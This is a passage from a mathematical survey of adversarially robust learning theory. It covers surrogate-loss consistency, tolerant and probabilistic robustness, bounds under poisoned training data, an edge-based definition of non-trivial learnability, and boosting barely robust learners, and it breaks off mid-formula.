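A learner that could ask for the missing labels might do better, depending on what it can ask. In the first query model in Gourdeau's thesis, the learner can ask for the target's label at individual points near its training inputs, but learning conjunctions under the uniform distribution still takes a number of queries exponential in the adversary's budget. With another kind of query, the learner asks whether its current hypothesis matches the target throughout a region around a training input, and gets a counterexample if it doesn't. If this region is smaller than the adversary's, learning on all distributions remains impossible for many classes. If the two regions are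 the same size, many classes become learnable, because each query reveals the error-region loss on one training example. In practice, few modellers have anyone who could answer such a question about every permitted version of an image.

### Surrogate losses and their own baseline

Both of these losses count errors. In training, practitioners instead minimize surrogate losses, which add a second baseline, the lowest attainable surrogate loss. A learner can come arbitrarily close to this baseline while its robust risk stays far above the lowest attainable robust risk.

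Suppose a classifier computes a score $f(z)$ and outputs 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. Let $s = 1$ for examples with label 1 and $s = -1$ for those with label 0. The product $s f(z)$ is then positive when the answer is right. A surrogate uses a decreasing function $\phi$ of that product, and in adversarial training the loss on an example is the worst value over the perturbation set:

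$$\sup_{z \in U(x)} \phi(s f(z)).$$

The hinge loss, $\phi(t) = \max(0, 1 - t)$, is a common choice. It is convex, so the average of its values at two points is never below its value at their midpoint.

In 2022 Meunier and co-authors showed that convex surrogates can fail in the presence of an adversary. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the adversary can shift inputs by up to $r$, all inputs lie strictly between $-r$ and $r$, and the two labels are equally common and have the same input distribution. Every classifier then has a robust risk of at least 0.5, and both constant classifiers attain it. But the scores $f(z) = wz$, with a small positive weight $w$, have a robust risk of 1, because the adversary can move any input to either a positive or a negative number and so can always cause an error.

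For an input $x$ with label 1, the worst shift leads to $x - r$ and a hinge loss of $1 + w(r - x)$. With label 0 it leads to $x + r$ and a hinge loss of $1 + w(r + x)$. The average is

$$1 + wr.$$

No score function can have a surrogate risk below 1. The adversary may leave $x$ where it is, and convexity gives

$$\tfrac12 \phi(f(x)) + \tfrac12 \phi(-f(x)) \geq \phi(0) = 1.$$

The score that is 0 everywhere attains this minimum. With $r = 1$ and $w = 0.001$, the surrogate's excess is therefore 0.001, while the robust risk exceeds its baseline by 0.5. As $w$ shrinks towards zero, so does the surrogate's excess, but the robust risk stays at 1.

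This cannot happen without an adversary. The labels here are coin flips, so every classifier has an ordinary risk of 0.5, and the sign of a score close to zero does not affect that risk. With an adversary, if the score changes sign within a perturbation set, even by a tiny amount, the adversary can cause an error whichever label is drawn, but the hinge loss barely changes.

Training in this example could still end at a better classifier. A constant score of 0.5 also has a surrogate risk of 1, but its robust risk is only 0.5. The surrogate loss is not consistent, meaning that a nearly minimal surrogate loss does not guarantee a nearly minimal robust risk.

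Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) determined which surrogates have this property on every distribution, when the learner may choose any score function. Under mild assumptions on $\phi$, the condition is

$$\inf_t \tfrac12\big(\phi(t) + \phi(-t)\big) < \phi(0).$$

No convex surrogate satisfies this condition, by the inequality above. The ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1, satisfies it because at $t = 1$ the average is $\tfrac12(0 + 1) = 0.5$, which is less than $\phi(0) = 1$.

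For the ramp loss, a direct argument gives an even stronger result. The ramp loss is always at least as large as the error count. If a score takes only the values 1 and $-1$, the two are equal. So the lowest attainable ramp risk equals the adversarial Bayes risk $R_U^*$, and for any score $f$,

$$R_U(f; D) - R_U^* \leq \text{ramp risk of } f - \text{lowest ramp risk}.$$

In the example, every score $wz$ with a positive $w$ has a ramp risk of 1, which is 0.5 above the minimum, so the surrogate fully reflects the failure. But the ramp loss is flat wherever the answer is wrong, so gradient-based training gets no information about how to correct a misclassified example.

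A convex surrogate can still be consistent on a particular distribution. For a certain family of surrogates, this happens exactly when the best robust classifier is unique in the sense defined earlier. That condition fails here, for the same reason as with the two Gaussian clouds at $r = 1.2$. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) also addresses how fast the robust risk approaches its minimum as the surrogate's excess risk shrinks, which consistency alone does not determine.

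The total surrogate loss is more informative than its excess. The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the adversary can cause an error, so

$$R_U(f; D) \leq \text{total hinge risk of } f.$$

A total hinge risk of 0.2 therefore guarantees a robust risk of at most 0.2, for any distribution and any score function. In the example the total is 1.001, which guarantees nothing. If the adversarial Bayes risk is zero and some classifier attains it, a score of 1 or $-1$ according to that classifier has zero hinge risk. The surrogate's excess then equals its total, so reducing it to zero does bring the robust risk to zero. (In practice, a training algorithm only searches for the worst $z$ in each perturbation set, so the hinge loss that it reports may be too low.)

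## Guarantees against a weaker benchmark or a weaker adversary

Researchers have also relaxed the agnostic guarantee, usually to obtain simpler learners or smaller samples. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) distinguishes relaxations that weaken the benchmark from those that change the loss. Weakening the benchmark raises the bound on the learner's robust risk, while weakening the adversary lowers the baseline but gives a classifier with less robustness. A guarantee is empty when its bound is at least the trivial loss, because the better of the two constant classifiers then satisfies it.

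### Tolerant learning

People who want a robust classifier seldom know exactly which radius they need. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, see little point in coming arbitrarily close to a benchmark whose radius was itself a somewhat arbitrary choice. In their tolerant version, the adversary who attacks the learner has radius $r$, but the benchmark is the best member of $H$ at the larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$. If $U(x)$ and $V(x)$ are the balls around $x$ with these two radii, the guarantee is

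$$R_U(A(S); D) \leq \inf_{h \in H} R_V(h; D) + \varepsilon.$$

The benchmark is never below the baseline loss, because $V(x)$ contains $U(x)$. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds, thresholds have a baseline loss of 0.159 at radius $r = 0.5$. A tolerance of $\gamma = 0.2$ raises the benchmark to 0.212, the baseline loss at radius 0.6. A tolerance of $\gamma = 1$ raises it to 0.5, the baseline loss at radius 1. A constant classifier then satisfies the guarantee, even though a threshold with a robust risk of 0.159 exists. In this example, a constant classifier satisfies the guarantee whenever $(1+\gamma)r \geq 1$, so at radius 0.9 a tolerance of 12% is enough.

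The effect on real data depends on $H$. On the CIFAR-10 training images, doubling the usual radius leaves the computed minimum at zero. Trained networks are more sensitive to the radius. The loss under attack of the small adversarially trained network mentioned earlier rises from 0.53 at 8/255 to 0.78 at 16/255. If $H$ contained no better classifier at either radius, setting $\gamma = 1$ would raise the benchmark by about 0.25.

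In return, tolerance makes a very simple learner possible. In the realizable case, where some member of $H$ has zero robust risk under $V$, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* uses two steps:

1. Run RERM with the larger perturbation sets $V(x)$ to get a classifier $\hat h$ in $H$.
2. Label each new input $z$ with the majority label that $\hat h$ gives in the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$.

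Suppose this smoothed classifier is wrong at some $z$ in $U(x)$. Then $\hat h$ is wrong on at least half of the small ball around $z$, which lies entirely inside $V(x)$. In $p$ dimensions the small ball fills a share $(\gamma/(1+\gamma))^p$ of $V(x)$, so $\hat h$ is wrong on at least half that share of $V(x)$. When $H$ has finite VC dimension, a finite set of points in $V(x)$ is enough to hit every error region of that size. The infinite perturbation set therefore behaves like a finite one, for which RERM works. In the signature class, the errors that make RERM fail without tolerance are at single points, and smoothing removes them if the perturbation sets are balls in Euclidean space.

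The sample size, up to logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{d\,\big(\log d + p \log(1 + 1/\gamma)\big) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, and $\gamma = 0.2$, the term $p\log(1+1/\gamma)$ is about 5,500. The first such learner, by Ashtiani and colleagues, only adds random perturbations to the training inputs, runs an ordinary learner and smooths its output. This was the first PAC-type guarantee for a method of that kind, which practitioners already used, but its sample size grows exponentially with the dimension.

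When tolerant learning appeared, its sample bounds were much better than those for the original problem. The 2026 bagging results removed that advantage without needing tolerance. As Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge, the tolerant learners are still "almost proper", meaning that the output is a smoothed member of $H$ instead of a vote among many. The tolerant learner also calls RERM only once, whereas bagging may need a number of calls exponential in $d$. However, smoothing means that each prediction requires a majority over a ball.

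Tolerance does not make fully proper learning possible in general. For any upper limit on $\gamma$, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn with any tolerance up to that limit, even in the realizable case and with Euclidean balls.

Hanneke and Shaeiri get a proper learner without tolerance, but their result depends on the class. They use the projection number of $H$, the smallest $k \geq 2$ such that, for any finite collection of members of $H$, some member of $H$ agrees with the collection's majority wherever fewer than $1/k$ of the collection disagrees with it. If $k$ is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of $(k d \log k + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable case. The combined signature class has no finite $k$, because a large collection of its members can have only one member that disagrees with the majority at each weak spot, yet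 every member of the class has a weak spot.

### Multiples of the baseline

A multiplicative guarantee has the form

$$R_U(A(S); D) \leq \alpha \inf_{h \in H} R_U(h; D) + \varepsilon$$

for some $\alpha > 1$. The excess loss may then remain at $\alpha - 1$ times the baseline however much data the learner gets. If the trivial loss is $T$, the guarantee is empty once the baseline reaches $(T - \varepsilon)/\alpha$. With balanced labels, $\alpha = 2$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, that happens at a baseline of 1/4. In the medical example, where 5% of images show an abnormality, it happens at 0.025.

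Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, prove a guarantee with $\alpha = 2$ for a learner that is not given $U$ but can submit a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attack oracle. The oracle either confirms that the classifier is robustly correct on the example or returns a perturbation that the classifier mislabels. The learner predicts by a weighted vote and reduces the weight of hypotheses that err. Whenever the vote errs, hypotheses with at least half of the total weight err too, so the vote makes at most about twice as many errors as the best hypothesis.

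The sample size depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best online learner when some member of $H$ labels the sequence. It is about $\log_2 n$ for a class of $n$ thresholds, so it is infinite for the class of all thresholds on the real line, even though that class has VC dimension 1. Montasser and colleagues also have a learner without the factor 2, whose sample size depends only on the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension. But its bound on the number of calls to the attack oracle is exponential in the sample size $m$, while the bound for the vote, which has the factor 2, is of order $m^2$.

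Attias and others reduced the number of labelled examples needed in a semi-supervised setting, where the learner also gets unlabelled inputs. The number they need depends on how many whole perturbation sets $H$ can label in every way. They showed that in the agnostic case this reduction is possible with $\alpha = 3$ but not with $\alpha = 1$. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* gives a simpler learner that combines the factor 3 with tolerance, though its label count depends on a somewhat larger dimension.

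The next table compares these guarantees for thresholds and the two Gaussian clouds, with a negligible $\varepsilon$.

| Guarantee | Bound on the robust risk at $r = 0.5$ | Empty from radius |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.159 | 1 |
| Tolerant, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.212 | 0.83 |
| Twice the baseline | 0.317 | 0.66 |
| Three times the baseline | 0.476 | 0.52 |
| Tolerant, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three times the benchmark, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.636 | 0.43 |

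A learner may do much better than its bound, so an empty guarantee does not show that the learner is bad. But each of these relaxations only raises the bound, so none of them can make an empty standard guarantee informative.

### An adversary who perturbs at random

Raman and colleagues study an adversary who cannot search for the worst perturbation and draws one at random. For a chosen $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the probabilistically robust loss is

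$$\ell^\rho(h; x, y) = \mathbf{1}\big[P_z(h(z) \neq y) > \rho\big],$$

where $z$ is a random perturbation of $x$. The classifier may fail on a share $\rho$ of the perturbations at no cost. The guarantee is again a risk within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $H$, now with this loss on both sides. A constant classifier has the same risk as before, and every error under the new loss is also an error under the robust loss. So the baseline can only fall and the edge can only grow.

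When a point on the real line is shifted by a uniformly random amount in $[-r, r]$, more than a fraction $\rho$ of the shifts cause a threshold classifier to err exactly when the worst shift of up to $(1 - 2\rho)r$ does. For the two Gaussian clouds at $r = 1$, allowing 10% of the shifts to cause errors is therefore equivalent to reducing the radius to 0.8. This lowers the baseline for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.345, so a learner can beat the constant classifiers.

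The remaining protection depends on the dimension. Suppose the data are strings of 100 bits, each labeled by its first bit, and the random perturbation either leaves the string alone or flips one bit, with all 101 outcomes equally likely. The classifier that outputs the first bit fails on 1/101 of the perturbations, so at $\rho = 0.01$ its loss falls from 1 to 0, although an attacker who can choose the bit still causes an error on every string. Similarly, if the perturbation is a random point in a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ in 3,072 dimensions, a halfspace with $\rho = 0.01$ only has to withstand worst-case changes of about $0.04r$, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the normal to the halfspace's boundary. This is a reasonable standard for random noise, but a poor one for an attacker who can search for a perturbation that causes an error.

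The change of loss does not by itself make proper learning possible. Raman and colleagues show that for every $\rho$ below 1 some class of VC dimension at most 1 has no proper learner, even with uniform perturbations in a ball. The problem disappears if the loss increases gradually:

$$\min\left(\frac{P_z(h(z) \neq y)}{\rho},\, 1\right).$$

Choosing the member of $H$ with the lowest average gradual loss then works for every class of finite VC dimension. Because the gradual loss lies between $\ell^\rho$ and the robust loss, the learner's probabilistically robust risk is at most the original baseline plus $\varepsilon$. The sample bound grows in proportion to $1/\rho^2$, apart from a logarithm, so reducing $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by about 100.

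### An adversary who chooses a distribution

In *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues let the adversary choose a probability distribution from a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, which then generates the perturbed input. The loss on an example is the highest error probability that the adversary can cause:

$$\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}(x)} P_{z \sim u}[h(z) \neq y].$$

This loss equals the robust loss if every distribution in the set produces a single fixed point, and the average error under random noise if the set contains only one distribution. With at most $k$ distributions per input, minimizing the empirical loss over $H$ is a successful proper learner for any class $H$ of finite VC dimension, and the sample size depends only logarithmically on $k$. The agnostic definition still bounds only the excess loss.

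Whether this loss lowers the baseline depends on when the noise is added. Suppose the adversary first moves $x$ to any $x'$ within distance $r$, and noise is then added to $x'$. This is the original problem with a classifier that randomizes its answers. If two inputs with opposite labels can both be moved to $x'$, their losses add up to at least 1, because the probabilities of answering 0 and 1 at $x'$ add up to 1. The optimal-transport bound therefore still applies, and no classifier gets below the adversarial Bayes risk. In the Gaussian example at $r = 0.5$, adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 after the adversary's move raises the loss of the threshold at 0 from 0.159 to 0.240.

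If the set contains only the noise around the clean input, the same threshold has a loss of 0.079. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a low loss of this kind carries over to shifted inputs, because the noise around $x'$ has nearly the same distribution as the noise around $x$ when $x'$ is close to $x$. The shift can raise the loss by at most the total variation distance between the two noise distributions, which here is up to 0.383. Adding this to 0.079 gives a bound of 0.462, which is below the trivial loss of 0.5. The true loss against an adversary who shifts the input is 0.240, far below this bound but about three times the loss from noise around the clean input alone.

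### Radii that adapt to the data

A single radius can be too large for one part of the data and too small for another. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an example with four equally likely points in the plane. Two points with opposite labels are 0.2 apart, and another such pair, far away, is 1.1 apart. At radius 0.3, no classifier can be robustly correct on both points of the closer pair, so the baseline is at least 1/4. At a radius just below 0.1, a classifier can be robustly correct on all four points, but its decision boundary may pass very close to a point in the wider pair without increasing the robust loss.

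Chowdhury and Urner therefore take the required radius from the data. For each point $x$, they use the largest ball around $x$ on which the most accurate classifier's label is constant. Outside the data, that classifier uses the label of the nearest class. Their adaptive loss counts an error at $x$ if $h$ mislabels $x$ or changes its label anywhere in the ball. The most accurate classifier's adaptive loss equals its ordinary loss, so if $H$ contains this classifier, the baseline is the ordinary Bayes risk.

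This lower baseline can come with a larger excess, as it did for the error-region loss. In the earlier example with uniform inputs between 0 and 1, the true threshold at 0.5 has zero adaptive loss. The threshold at 0.501 has an adaptive loss of 0.5, because moving down from any $x$ above 0.501, its label changes slightly before the true label does. A learner that finds the boundary almost exactly therefore does no better than a constant classifier, which also has a loss of 0.5.

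The paper acknowledges that the definition is not technically a valid loss function, since it depends on an unknown classifier. The empirical version uses a radius of $c$ times the distance from each training input to the nearest training input with a different label. For $c \leq 1/2$, balls with opposite labels never overlap. This version also removes the discontinuity. In the uniform example, with distances measured over the whole population, the threshold at 0.501 has a loss of 0.002 at $c = 1/2$, and the baseline is still zero.

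But the radii shrink wherever the data require it. For example, when labels are coin flips, a nearest-neighbour classifier has zero empirical adaptive loss on any sample without repeated inputs, although there is nothing to learn. In the uniform example, the adaptive loss does not count the 20% of inputs on which shifts of up to 0.1 make the true threshold err. The adaptive loss is suitable when label changes near the boundary are legitimate, but a low value does not guarantee protection against an attacker with a fixed budget.

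### Corrupted training data

The question of when a bound becomes trivial also arises when an adversary corrupts the training data but not the test inputs. In agnostic noise, a function in $H$ determines the true labels, but the adversary replaces it with one that differs from it with probability at most $\eta$, and the learner sees only the replacement's labels. The lowest error a deterministic classifier can guarantee on the true labels is $2\eta$. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that randomized classifiers can reduce this to $\eta + \varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

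For example, suppose two targets disagree only on a single input that makes up 60% of the data, and let $\eta = 0.3$. The adversary can label this input by a fair coin flip whichever target is the true one, so the learner cannot tell them apart with any amount of data. A deterministic classifier has an error of 0.6 for one of the targets, while a classifier that flips a coin on this input has an error of 0.3 for both. Guessing every label by a coin flip has an error of 0.5, so a bound of $2\eta$ is trivial once $\eta$ reaches 1/4, while a bound of $\eta$ is non-trivial until $\eta$ reaches 1/2.

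Blanc also settles two stronger models. In malicious noise, each training example has probability $\eta$ of being made up by the adversary. In nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and then corrupts a fraction $\eta$ of it.

| Noise | Deterministic optimum | Reaches 1/2 at | Randomized optimum | Reaches 1/2 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | $2\eta$ | $\eta = 1/4$ | $\eta$ | $\eta = 1/2$ |
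| Nasty | $2\eta$ | $\eta = 1/4$ | $3\eta/2$ | $\eta = 1/3$ |
| Malicious | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\eta = 1/3$ | $\eta/(2(1-\eta))$ | $\eta = 1/2$ |

The optimal error under nasty noise falls to $\eta$ if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. The improvements all require improper learners, because random mixtures of members of $H$ are not enough. They also depend on measuring error against the true labels. Under agnostic noise, ordinary empirical risk minimization already achieves an error of about $\eta$ against the corrupted labels.

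An adversary who knows which test example the learner will face can do more damage. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, let the adversary see both the training sample and the test example before changing a share $\eta$ of the sample. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and large samples, the lowest excess loss that a learner can guarantee is of order

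$$\min\big(\sqrt{d\eta},\, 1\big)$$

up to logarithmic factors. In the realizable case the corresponding error is of order $d\eta$.

Here too the learner must randomize. Suppose there is only one input and its label, 0 or 1, is a fair coin flip. In $n$ training examples the two label counts typically differ by about $\sqrt n$, so the adversary can change about that many examples to make the majority favour the wrong label for the test example. A learner that follows the majority is then almost always wrong. A randomized learner can instead raise its probability of answering 1 linearly, from 0 when the share of 1s is $\tfrac12 - \sqrt\eta$ to 1 when it is $\tfrac12 + \sqrt\eta$. Changing a share $\eta$ of the examples then moves that probability by at most $\sqrt\eta/2$, which is 0.005 when $\eta = 0.0001$.

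A larger sample does not reduce this excess if the adversary can corrupt a fixed share of the examples. With balanced labels and a baseline of 0.4, the bound reaches the trivial loss of 0.5 when $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. For $d = 10$, this happens when the adversary corrupts one example in a thousand.

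## Stating and checking a non-trivial form of learnability

The agnostic definition sets no lower limit on the edge. Adding one fixes this without changing the benchmark or the loss. The definition below combines the earlier ones and does not seem to have been published in exactly this form, though several published definitions come close.

### The edge-based definition

Fix a class $H$, a perturbation set $U$, a number $\gamma > 0$ and a non-empty family $\mathcal{P}$ of data distributions. Write $T(D)$ for the trivial loss on $D$. Then $H$ is robustly learnable with edge $\gamma$ on $\mathcal{P}$ if two conditions hold:

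1. For every $D$ in $\mathcal{P}$, $\;T(D) - \inf_{h \in H} R_U(h; D) \geq \gamma$.
2. For every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there are a sample size and a learning rule $A$ such that, for every $D$ in $\mathcal{P}$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\;R_U(A(S); D) \leq \inf_{h \in H} R_U(h; D) + \varepsilon$.

A learner beats the better constant classifier by the edge minus the learner's excess loss. Under these conditions, a learner with $\varepsilon < \gamma$ therefore beats every constant classifier by at least $\gamma - \varepsilon$.

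The second condition is the old guarantee, which every class of finite VC dimension satisfies on all distributions. The first condition depends only on the data, the adversary and the class, not on the learner, and it needs a separate argument.

The family cannot contain every distribution, since the edge is never positive when only one label occurs. One workable family contains every distribution on the real line in which the two labels are equally common, each label's points are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, and the means are at least 2 apart, with label 1 on the left. Against shifts of up to 0.5, thresholds have a baseline of at most 0.159 on each of these distributions, so they are robustly learnable with edge 0.341 on this family.

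If $\mathcal{P}$ consists of all distributions with an edge of at least $\gamma$, the first condition holds automatically. However, this family is empty for parities against a one-bit adversary. Even when it isn't empty, users cannot tell from the definition whether their own data distribution belongs to it.

Hopkins and colleagues already define robust learning over a named family of distributions, but their agnostic version bounds only the excess. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) describes a closer notion, the weak agnostic learner, though without an adversary. This definition measures a classifier by its correlation with the labels, which is 1 minus twice the error, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. An $(\alpha, \beta)$-weak agnostic learner must return a predictor with correlation at least $\beta$ whenever some member of the class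 has correlation at least $\alpha$. Boosting then produces a predictor whose correlation is within about $\alpha$ of the best in the class.

This definition also requires the learner to succeed only when a good predictor exists, but it compares the learner with a coin flip. If 1% of the labels are 1, always predicting 0 gives a correlation of 0.98 and passes almost any test of this kind. The edge excludes that case because it compares the learner with the better constant predictor.

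### What a small edge costs

To keep half of the edge, the learner needs $\varepsilon = \gamma/2$. The agnostic bound then gives a sample size of order

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}.$$

An edge of 0.02 therefore requires 400 times as many examples as an edge of 0.4. With $d + \log(1/\delta) = 15$ and a constant of 1 in the bound on the excess, the two edges require 150,000 and 375 examples, respectively.

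In the worst case this growth is unavoidable, even without an adversary. Suppose there are $d$ equally likely inputs, each with a hidden bit, and each input's label agrees with its bit with probability $\tfrac12 + \gamma$. If the class can produce every pattern of bits and half of the bits are 1, the edge is $\gamma$. To achieve half of that edge, a learner must get at least three quarters of the bits right, which takes on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ examples of each input.

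When one label is rare, learning can take far fewer examples than the formula suggests. Suppose the trivial loss is 0.01 and the baseline is 0.005, so the learner needs an excess of 0.0025. The formula gives a sample size of 2.4 million. The sharper bound by Hanneke and Shaeiri, in which the excess shrinks with the baseline, gives about 22,400 under the same assumptions about constants. When the edge is a fixed share of a small trivial loss, the sample size grows only in proportion to one over that loss.

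### Capping the baseline instead

One can also exclude empty guarantees by requiring a baseline of zero, capping the baseline at a fixed number, or capping it at a fraction of the trivial loss. If all distributions in the family have the same label frequencies, the two caps and the edge condition are equivalent once their numbers are converted. For example, on balanced data with two labels, a cap of 0.4 is an edge of 0.1. The conditions are no longer equivalent when the frequencies vary or when someone reuses a number from one problem in another.

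The table shows how large a baseline each condition allows.

| Data | Trivial loss | Cap of 0.1 | Edge of at least 0.1 | At most half the trivial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two balanced labels | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| One label with frequency 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 (a constant meets it) | impossible | 0.005 |
| Ten balanced classes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

A fixed cap on baseline loss works worst when a label is rare, because a constant classifier already meets it. With ten classes, the same cap may be too strict. On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation radius, the best network has a robust loss of about 0.26, far better than a constant classifier, but the true baseline loss is unknown, so nobody can say whether it meets the cap.

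Requiring the baseline loss to be zero is too strict in some cases and too weak in others. The condition fails if even one label in a thousand is random. When it holds, the edge is only as large as the trivial loss, which may be 0.01 or less.

The relative cap adjusts to the scale of the problem and is the best of these for a family with mixed label frequencies. It still needs a lower limit on the trivial loss, because if the baseline is at most $(1-\kappa)T(D)$, the excess has to stay below $\kappa T(D)$, and no single sample size is enough for that when $T(D)$ can be arbitrarily small.

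### Rare labels and unequal errors

Even the relative cap can be the wrong test for a rare disease. For example, 100 images in a set of 10,000 medical images might show an abnormality. A classifier robustly detects an abnormal image if the adversary cannot make the classifier label it "normal". A false alarm is a normal image that the adversary can make the classifier label "abnormal".

| Classifier | Robustly detected, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Robust risk | Sum of the two error rates |
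|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 1 |
| A | 60 | 30 | 0.0070 | 0.403 |
| B | 90 | 99 | 0.0109 | 0.110 |

Classifier B has a higher robust risk than the constant classifier, yet most doctors would choose it. The last column is the share of abnormal images missed plus the share of normal images that raise a false alarm. For both constant classifiers, this sum is exactly 1, whatever the perturbation set and however rare the disease.

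Half of the sum is the robust risk on a reweighted distribution in which the two labels are equally common. The edge-based definition applies unchanged to that distribution, with a trivial loss of 0.5. Reweighting requires more data, since a learner has to draw about 100,000 images to get 1,000 abnormal ones.

If the two errors have known costs, the comparison can use those. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2024), in *Of Dice and Games*, work out which loss guarantees are trivial in this setting, without an adversary and with labels that come from a function in a known class. Let a missed abnormality cost $w_-$ and a false alarm $w_+$. A guess that ignores the input can always keep the expected cost down to

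$$V = \frac{w_+ w_-}{w_+ + w_-}.$$

With $w_- = 1$ and $w_+ = 0.25$, calling an image abnormal with probability 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.2 whichever label is correct. Bressan and colleagues prove that, with two labels, boosting can turn any guarantee below $V$ into an arbitrarily small loss, while a biased coin satisfies any guarantee at $V$ or above.

The threshold $V$ applies to a learner that must handle every label frequency. If abnormalities are known to have a frequency of 1%, always predicting "normal" has a loss of only 0.01, so a guarantee of 0.1 is below $V$ but still worse than a constant prediction on those data. For a specific family of distributions, the trivial loss on each distribution is a stricter baseline.

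### Many classes

With ten balanced classes, a constant classifier has a loss of 0.9, so even a poor classifier can beat it. In CIFAR-10, six classes are animals and four are vehicles. A classifier that robustly separates the two groups, then labels every animal a cat and every vehicle a ship, has a loss of 0.8. That is 0.1 lower than the constant classifier's loss, though the classifier never recognizes eight of the ten classes.

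The same problem arose in boosting theory. In *Multiclass Boosting*, Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues (2023) give an example with three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose correct labels are 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The available classifiers label $c$ correctly but give $a$ and $b$ the same label, either 1 or 2. Under any weighting of the three inputs, one of these classifiers has an accuracy of at least 1/2, well above the 1/3 of random guessing. Yet no combination of them can label both $a$ and $b$ correctly.

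The better constant is a somewhat stricter comparison here than random guessing among three labels. If $a$ and $b$ each make up half the data, a constant is also right half the time, and the edge is zero. But if all three inputs are equally common, the edge is 1/3, so there can be an edge on one distribution even when nothing in $H$ separates some pair of classes.

Brukhim and colleagues solve this by giving the learner a list of $k$ candidate labels for each example. Whenever the lists contain the correct labels, the learner's accuracy must exceed $1/k$ by some $\gamma$, for every $k \geq 2$. Boosting then reaches arbitrarily high accuracy. Their paper has no adversary, but the case $k = 2$ suggests adding a simple requirement to the edge-based definition, that the learner have an edge on each pair of classes when the two are equally common. The cat-and-ship classifier fails this requirement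 on cats and dogs, where its loss is 0.5.

### Real-valued predictions

Attias and Hanneke (2022), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, extend the agnostic definition to labels between 0 and 1. One of their losses is the largest error that the adversary can cause, raised to a power $p \geq 1$:

$$\sup_{z \in U(x)} |h(z) - y|^p.$$

A constant prediction $a$ has loss $|a - y|^p$ under every perturbation set, so the trivial loss again depends only on the labels. For $p = 2$ it is their variance, and the edge divided by this variance is a robust version of $R^2$, the share of variance that a regression explains.

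For example, let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let $y = x$, and let the adversary shift $x$ by up to 0.1. The labels have a variance of 0.083. The prediction $h(x) = x$, cut off at 0 and 1, has a robust squared loss of at most 0.01, so a class that contains it has an edge of at least 0.073, or 88% of the variance. If the labels are instead uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, their variance is only 0.0033, so always predicting 0.5 meets a fixed loss cap of 0.01.

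The paper's second loss counts an error only if the adversary can push the prediction at least $\eta$ away from the label. In the realizable case, some member of $H$ has zero loss at cutoff $\eta$, and the learner's loss must be at most $\varepsilon$ at the looser cutoff $\eta + \beta$. If $\eta + \beta$ is above 0.5, always predicting 0.5 meets this requirement on every distribution, because no label is more than 0.5 away. So a zero baseline doesn't make the guarantee meaningful here either, and the trivial loss has to be computed at the learner's cutoff, $\eta + \beta$.

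A small edge can also cost more than it does in classification. Up to logarithmic factors, Attias and Hanneke's sample size for the first loss is

$$\frac{\mathrm{fat}(H, \varepsilon/p)\,\cdot\,\mathrm{fat}^*(H, \varepsilon/p)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where the two factors are the fat-shattering dimension and its dual at scale $\varepsilon/p$. Both can grow as the scale shrinks, so halving the edge may more than quadruple the bound.

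### Starting from a small robust advantage

Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, begin with a learner that is robust on only a small share $\beta$ of the data, perhaps 10%. They assume that an unknown target function with zero robust risk generates the labels. If the adversary can move inputs by up to $r$, a barely robust learner must output a classifier $h$ that

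- mislabels at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of unaltered inputs, and
- gives a single label to the whole ball of radius $2r$ around $x$, for at least a share $\beta$ of the inputs $x$.

The learner must achieve this with high probability on every distribution where the target has zero robust risk. For a general perturbation set, the ball of radius $2r$ becomes the set of all inputs that share a perturbation with $x$. A constant classifier satisfies the second requirement with $\beta = 1$, so only the limit on ordinary errors excludes it.

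Their algorithm turns such a learner into a strongly robust one. It first trains a classifier $h_1$. Given a possibly altered input $z$, it checks the ball of radius $r$ around $z$, which contains every original input the adversary could have started from. If $h_1$ gives the whole ball one label, the algorithm outputs that label, and otherwise it abstains. Since the original $x$ is in the ball, the adversary can make the algorithm abstain but cannot make it output a label other than $h_1(x)$. If $h_1$ is constant within $2r$ of $x$, the adversary cannot make it abstain either.

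The algorithm then trains $h_2$ on examples on which the adversary can force $h_1$ to abstain, and so on. An input passes down this cascade until some classifier gives an answer. After $t$ rounds the share of inputs on which every classifier can be made to abstain is at most $(1-\beta)^t$, and the total robust risk is at most

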